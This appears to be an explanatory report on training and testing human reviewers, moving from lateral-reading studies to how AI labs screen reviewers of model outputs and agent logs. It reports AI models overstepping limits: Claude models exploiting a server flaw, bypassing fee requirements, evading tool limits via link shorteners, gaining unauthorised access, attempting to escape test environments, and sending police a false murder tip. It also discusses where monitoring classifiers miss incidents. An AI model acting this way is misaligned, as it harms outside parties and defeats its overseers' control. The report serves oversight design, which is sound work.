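*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared 271 American high school students who had six lessons in lateral reading with 228 who had their usual government classes. The trained students improved significantly more at judging whether online sources were credible. According to Stanford's account of the study, *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022), their scores doubled but were still only half of the possible points.

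This experiment was weaker than you might expect from the number of students. According to Education Week (2020), the researchers randomly assigned three of the district's six high schools to use the new lessons. A statistical analysis can account for students being grouped in schools, but it can't make up for having so few schools. One school with unusually good teachers could have affected the result.

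The lessons taught students to recognise reliable sources as well as unreliable ones. In one sample lesson, Wineburg and colleagues used the plain-looking website of a respected malaria charity, which students might wrongly dismiss because it had a ".com" address and asked for donations. It also used a post by a doctor with over 280,000 followers, whose medical claims regulators had criticised. Students had to look up both the charity and the doctor. Looking up a source can help people tell reliable information from unreliable information because it gives them new evidence, whereas a warning may only change how they treat the evidence they already have.

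The test was less balanced. Most of its tasks involved only a doubtful source, so students could have gained some marks by being suspicious of everything. It was also very similar to the lessons. Before and after the course, for example, students had to judge a climate website funded by fossil fuel companies. The results show that students could use the method on new websites, but not that they got better at finding other kinds of errors.

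Later studies of lateral reading had many more students but weaker comparisons. *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking* (Wineburg, 2025) reports that the scores of 3,488 college students rose by 18% over a course with 150 minutes of online lessons, but mentions no control group. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) covered 2,278 students, 316 of whom were in classes with a matched control group. The programme's own summary, CTRL-F's *The Evidence*, says students read laterally 11% of the time before the lessons and 59% afterwards, and kept the skills for at least six weeks.

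*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, a French study by Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), tested whether students could apply a general checking routine to a new subject. Students aged about 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer, and deciding whether to ask again. None of the practice involved science. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, using the researchers' suggested prompts or writing their own. Half of the suggested prompts left out important information.

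Workshop students who used one of these incomplete prompts asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the control group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers were modestly better. They rejected 49% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 33% in the control group, but they also rejected slightly more of the good prompts (26%, compared with 21%).

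This is the best sign that a practised routine can carry over to new material, but the study wasn't randomised. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. Also, 27 students who attended it missed the test, and the researchers excluded 19 others who didn't finish. The 76 who remained in the workshop group may have been more diligent than the 40 in the control group.

### Do procedures work better than warnings?

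The lateral reading lessons and the French workshop fit the idea that teaching people a procedure helps them catch errors. The journal trial fits it badly, because a full day of training in appraising papers helped reviewers find less than one additional error out of nine. Checklists, which are also procedures, produced no clear gain for code reviewers. By contrast, a single instruction to look for security flaws helped code reviewers a great deal, and one screen of text helped in two of the three tissue experiments.

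The difficulty of the check may matter more than whether the training includes a procedure.

| Training | Time | What people had to do to catch an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about an AI's labels | One screen of text | Compare two colours | Helped in two of three experiments |
| Lesson about ChatGPT | 4 minutes | Solve a maths puzzle | More false alarms, no clear gain in catches |
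| Missed alarms in training | 1 hour | Check the system when no alarm sounds | Large gain, but only for missed alarms |
| Lateral reading | 5 to 6 hours | Look up who runs a website | Scores doubled |
| Workshop for journal reviewers | 1 day | Find flaws in a trial's methods | Slightly fewer than one extra error in nine |

On this view, short training works when it prompts people to do a check they can already do. For example, most teenagers can search for an organisation's name once somebody tells them to, but few people can learn to recognise a flawed clinical trial in a day.

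Two results don't fit. In the third tissue experiment, warned participants only had to compare two colours, yet they copied 32% of the wrong labels. Most of the engineering students accepted the assistant's wrong diagnosis, even though they had spent a four-hour session learning to diagnose faults by hand. About a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at all the readings they needed to prove it wrong. People who can check a machine's answer may not do so, or may still trust that answer over their own result.

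None of these trials compared a warning with a procedure on the same task, and the procedures took much longer to teach. Six hours of training in lateral reading may have beaten a one-screen warning simply because it was longer. In a fair test, two groups would train for the same amount of time, one with warnings and examples and the other by practising a procedure. Both groups would then check a mixture of correct and incorrect answers, including kinds of error that neither course had covered, and repeat the test several months later.

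## How AI labs could select, train and monitor reviewers

AI labs have to choose and train reviewers without waiting for such a trial. They need reviewers for several jobs. Specialist graders judge a model's answers in subjects such as biology. Other staff look for unintended behaviour in transcripts and agent logs, which record what a model wrote and did during a task. Experienced researchers judge whether AI-written safety research is worth pursuing or believing.

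### What labs publish about their reviewers

Labs publish more about the tests that specialists write than about how well those specialists catch mistakes. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) describes 750 life-science tasks that experts wrote for OpenAI. The UK government's AI Security Institute has experts write marking guidance for long scientific tasks, which software then uses to mark models' answers. If the guidance contains a mistake, the software repeats it each time it marks an answer, so a second expert's time is probably better spent checking the guidance than checking individual answers.

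OpenAI described its screening test for the InstructGPT labelers in 2022, but has published little about its annotators since. No lab seems to publish how it chooses or trains the people who read logs, or what share of planted failures they catch. More is known about researchers who judge safety proposals, but only because a few took part in a published study, which described their experience but not their record of finding flaws.

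### What log readers have to find

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on real websites and servers. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool.

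According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and used a form to send the police a false tip about someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description.

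Someone reading the log could easily have approved this, because filling in a form was a normal step in the task and the tip was short and fluent. To see the problem, the reader had to think about who would receive the form, or compare the tip with the page. The mistake was an error of meaning, like those most of Shafto's proofreaders missed.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, so most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic noticed. The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip because their website had marked it as spam.

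Possibly nobody had opened this log before, in which case better-trained readers wouldn't have found the tip any sooner. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic's review of transcripts began in July with cybersecurity tests and only later covered less dangerous work. Rijo also notes that Anthropic didn't say how many transcripts it reviewed or how many incidents it found, so outsiders can't calculate how common such actions are.

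Other cases required technical knowledge to recognize. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool on a university's server, so it found a script there that would return any file. It used this to copy the script's code, then exploited a flaw in that code to run commands. A reviewer who knew nothing about security might have thought the model was just solving a problem.

Anthropic says most of the cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This suggests that log readers could routinely check what the model did next whenever a website or tool refused a request. People can do this once told to, though nobody seems to have tested whether it helps them catch more mistakes.

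The number of logs is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It left out some tests that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in those tests, seven months after it happened. Anthropic discovered the omission only because staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

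Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the four known incidents and no others as serious. One person reading those 9.2 million at a minute each, for 2,000 hours a year, would have needed about 77 years. A reader who wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 1,000 would have raised about 9,200 false alarms along with the four real incidents.

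People therefore mostly see what software sends them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test environment and alerts a person. That person can dismiss false alarms but will never see an attempt the classifier misses. The large search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would do the same one time in 16.

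A lab could plant simulated failures before the first automated stage, then count how many reach a person and how many that person recognises. Reading a random sample of the remaining transcripts wouldn't solve the problem, because someone who read 10,000 of the 481 million would have had a less than 0.01% chance of seeing any of the four incidents.

Failures are far more common in some of the logs that reviewers read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by AISI. A person can read all 43 logs, and the tendency to miss rare failures should be much less of a problem.

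### Judging research without an answer key

*TASTE*, an August 2026 test of AI models' research judgement by Baig, Joren and Benton, used the opinions of ten safety researchers because there is no factual answer to which of two research proposals is better. They had between six months and four years of experience and came from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre. Four researchers scored each AI-written proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair.

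| Judgements included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

The researchers as a whole did no better than people choosing at random, who would agree 50% of the time. Discussion didn't help overall. Agreement rose to 68% only for the 65 of 353 judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence afterwards, and even the rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance. Discussion may have helped people realise which of their opinions were shaky without improving the opinions themselves.

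For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with 77% of these labels. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and none of the other models scored clearly above chance. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so these results don't rank the models reliably, but they suggest that labs can't yet give this job to a model.

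The 77% figure applies only to pairs that looked clear-cut to a confident expert, so a lab shouldn't expect that much agreement on ordinary proposals. A commenter on the online post about *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussion, the judges had 90 minutes to review 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. More time might have raised their agreement, but the study didn't test this.

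Where there is no answer key, a lab can have several researchers judge each case independently and state their confidence. If confident researchers disagree, the lab can treat the case as undecided. It would be risky to hire people for agreeing with a senior researcher, because applicants could just check which techniques that researcher likes. Models often did this when Baig and colleagues gave them examples of researchers' preferences.

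Some parts of a research review have right answers, so a lab could test reviewers on them by planting errors such as a coding bug, a missing control group or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the data, as Schroter's team did with medical papers. To score reviewers' other judgements, the lab could fund a few proposals they rejected along with those they liked, and see which produce useful results. This would be slow and expensive, but otherwise the lab wouldn't learn which rejected proposals were good.

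However, waiting for results isn't always safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that if reviewers wrongly accept evidence that a model is safe, the lab may discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous model. The paper also warns that several sound studies can lead to an overconfident conclusion if they all depend on the same assumption. Planting flaws in individual studies wouldn't test whether reviewers notice a shared assumption.

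### A programme for reviewers

AI labs could combine the methods that helped in other occupations into a six-step programme. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from people who weren't checking AI outputs.

| Step | Main evidence | Tested on AI outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Work-sample test | An X-ray test predicted how well airport screeners detected threats | Labs use quizzes, but no study compared screened and unscreened reviewers' catch rates |
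| Practice on known failures, with feedback | Adaptive image training for airport screeners; simulated faults for engineering students | Barely: a promising school workshop that wasn't randomised, and a tiny study in which examples didn't help |
| Own judgement before seeing the AI's | Experiments on reliance on AI advice | Yes, with mixed results |
| Planted errors of several kinds | Students searching for letters | Often to measure reviewers, but not to improve them |
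| Second reviewer with different blind spots | Double reading of mammograms | Only in part: people and models make different mistakes, but simple ways of combining them gain little |
| Protected time | Mammogram readers who set their own pace | No |

A work-sample test gives applicants real items from the job, many of them correct, and scores both their catch rate and their false alarm rate. Years of experience are a poor substitute, since they predicted little among code reviewers or Dutch radiologists. But a test will also misjudge many individuals, as PERFORMS did for mammogram readers. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an analysis of 393 applicants to MATS, compared those who were offered a place or put on the waiting list with those who weren't. A randomly chosen applicant from the first group would outscore one from the second about 63% of the time. Getting a place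 also doesn't show that someone does good work. A lab should use such a test to turn away people who clearly can't do the job, and then keep measuring those it hires.

New reviewers could then practise on failures the lab already understands, with an explanation after each one. Anthropic has published simulated cases in which an agent alters records, hides a code change, mislabels a transcript or coaches a person to act for it. These would make good practice material if the lab mixed them with many harmless logs.

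Reviewers should write down their own verdict before they see an AI's. When reviewers read logs, labs should hide the classifier's explanation at first and include some logs it didn't flag, so that reviewers don't treat an alert as proof. This step isn't enough on its own, since the teaching experts who judged videos first still missed most of the planted errors.

Labs should keep planting errors in reviewers' work after training, and the errors should cover every kind of failure the lab worries about. A reviewer who reads logs might get one with a stolen access token one week and one with an invented statement to a public agency the next. Practice with one kind of error seems to help little with catching other kinds, so a reviewer who sees only planted security failures may still miss a false tip about a murder.

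The results can also help a lab choose second reviewers. Suppose reviewer A catches 70 of 100 planted errors. B also catches 70, but only 10 of the 30 that A missed. C catches 60, including 20 of the 30 that A missed. A and B together catch 80 errors, while A and C catch 90, so C is the better partner despite a lower score. For agent logs, a security engineer and someone who knows how public agencies work might make a good pair.

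Protected time means reviewers set their own pace, take breaks when they want, and don't earn more for approving things quickly. The evidence for it comes from self-paced work such as mammography, and from the poor results of people who had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage. No experiment has given some reviewers of AI outputs more time than others and compared their catch rates.

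### How many planted errors are enough?

A catch rate is an estimate, and with few planted errors it is a rough one. If a reviewer catches 70 of 100, the 95% range for their true catch rate is about 61% to 79%:

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.70 ± 0.09

With 400 planted errors, the range narrows to 65.5% to 74.5%. Halving the range again would take 1,600 planted errors. A colleague who catches 60 of 100 may not be any worse than the first reviewer, because the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 13 percentage points either way.

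A reviewer's catch rate is harder to estimate for each kind of error separately. If the 100 planted errors are split evenly among five kinds, there are only 20 of each, and a reviewer who catches 14 of the 20 could have a true catch rate for that kind anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

Measuring a team's catch rate takes much less reviewing time than measuring each reviewer's. If twenty reviewers each get 20 different planted errors, the 400 results are enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about five percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the reviewers differ a lot. At ten minutes per item, this takes 67 hours of reviewing in total, while giving every reviewer 400 errors would take 1,333 hours. A lab could therefore monitor its teams continuously and use the longer test only when it has to decide something about an individual, such as whether to let them work alone.

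Writing the errors may take longer than reviewing them. If a specialist needs an hour to create and check each one, 400 errors would take ten working weeks. Real failures from old logs take less time to prepare, and labs can reuse them with different reviewers as long as the answers don't leak.

### Cheating, and errors nobody knows how to plant

Test answers leak, and some applicants cheat. In the analysis of MATS applicants, 24 people whom the programme had marked as cheating averaged 64.2 on the work test, almost the same as the average of 64.4 among those who "exceeded expectations". A lab couldn't have told the two groups apart from their scores alone. Labs should supervise at least part of the test, or ask applicants to explain their verdicts afterwards.

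Once hired, reviewers can inflate their catch rate by flagging more logs. They can also learn to recognise the logs planted to test them, as airport screeners might with unrealistic threat images. A lab can check for this by asking a few experienced people to sort planted logs from real ones. If they can do so without looking for the failure, the planted logs need to be more realistic.

Managers have an incentive to cheat as well, because easy planted errors make a lab's oversight look good. An outside organisation could choose the errors. After the October disclosures, Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, called for independent verification of AI systems, according to Bot Mutiny. The same argument applies to planted errors, though he wasn't talking about them.

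A harder problem is that people can plant only the errors they can imagine. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make "alien mistakes" that don't resemble human ones. In their example, an agent tests whether a model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

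Breast-screening programmes deal with a similar problem by tracking interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. A lab could do the same with failures found through complaints, outside researchers or later searches. For each one, it would check whether a reviewer had already passed the log, and if so, why. The police tip would have been a useful case. The lab could also use these failures to decide what to plant next.

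Two independent reviewers can also help estimate how many errors both of them missed, even if nobody planted any. Suppose A finds 40 real errors, B finds 30, and 24 of them are the same. B has then found 60% of A's errors. If B finds 60% of all errors, the total is about 50:

40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

They found 46 different errors between them, so both missed about four. But this assumes that they miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, more of their finds will overlap and the estimate will be too low. If all 30 of B's errors were also on A's list, the formula would give a total of 40, implying that they had missed nothing. An error that no human reviewer would notice doesn't affect the estimate.

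### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act will make competence a legal requirement for some overseers. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use. Those people must be able to override the system's output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

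An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate or number of training hours. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report on a 2025 seminar, lists what counts as effective oversight among the questions lawyers still have to settle. A company might therefore try to prove competence with a certificate from a short course. A measured catch rate and false alarm rate would be much better evidence, and the postponement gives companies time to collect it.

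These rules won't cover most reviewers who work for AI labs, because the duties concern high-risk systems in use. For example, they don't cover an annotator who rates chatbot answers for training or a researcher who judges safety proposals.

### Is skill really the problem?

Some researchers think reviewers lack power or time more than skill. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe one account of oversight in which a person needs enough control over the system, access to the relevant information, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

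Training reviewers to catch more errors helps less if managers don't act on their flags. If reviewers catch 80% of errors but managers act on only half of their flags, 40% of errors get fixed. Training that raised the catch rate to 90% would increase this to 45%. If managers acted on 90% of flags instead, it would rise to 72% with no improvement in reviewers' skill. A lab should therefore record what happens to each correct flag, as well as how many errors reviewers catch.

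The evidence on time is less direct. The software company that doubled its output with AI gave each code reviewer about twice as many changes, and reviewers approved many more without comment. The false murder tip also seems to have been a problem of coverage rather than skill. But the crowdworkers who checked greenhouse gas figures missed most errors that required them to know the rules, and more time would have helped with those only if they could look the rules up. Lack of time is probably the main problem for people who read logs, and lack of knowledge for many annotators and graders.

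Many questions that matter for this programme are still open. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, asks whether giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several raters or letting them discuss a case first would improve the training of AI models. It also asks whether it is worth spending longer on each judgement if that means making fewer, and whether people can learn which cases deserve more time.

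AISI wants trials of different procedures for auditing AI agents, including ways to keep human auditors attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. These auditors may not know the code they are checking. Some logs may contain private information they aren't allowed to see, and a tool that removes it could also remove the evidence of a failure.

A lab could test whether its reviewers need more time by giving a random half of them twice as long per item and planting the same errors in both groups' work. If both groups caught about the same share of the errors, the lab would know to spend the money on training or on different reviewers instead.
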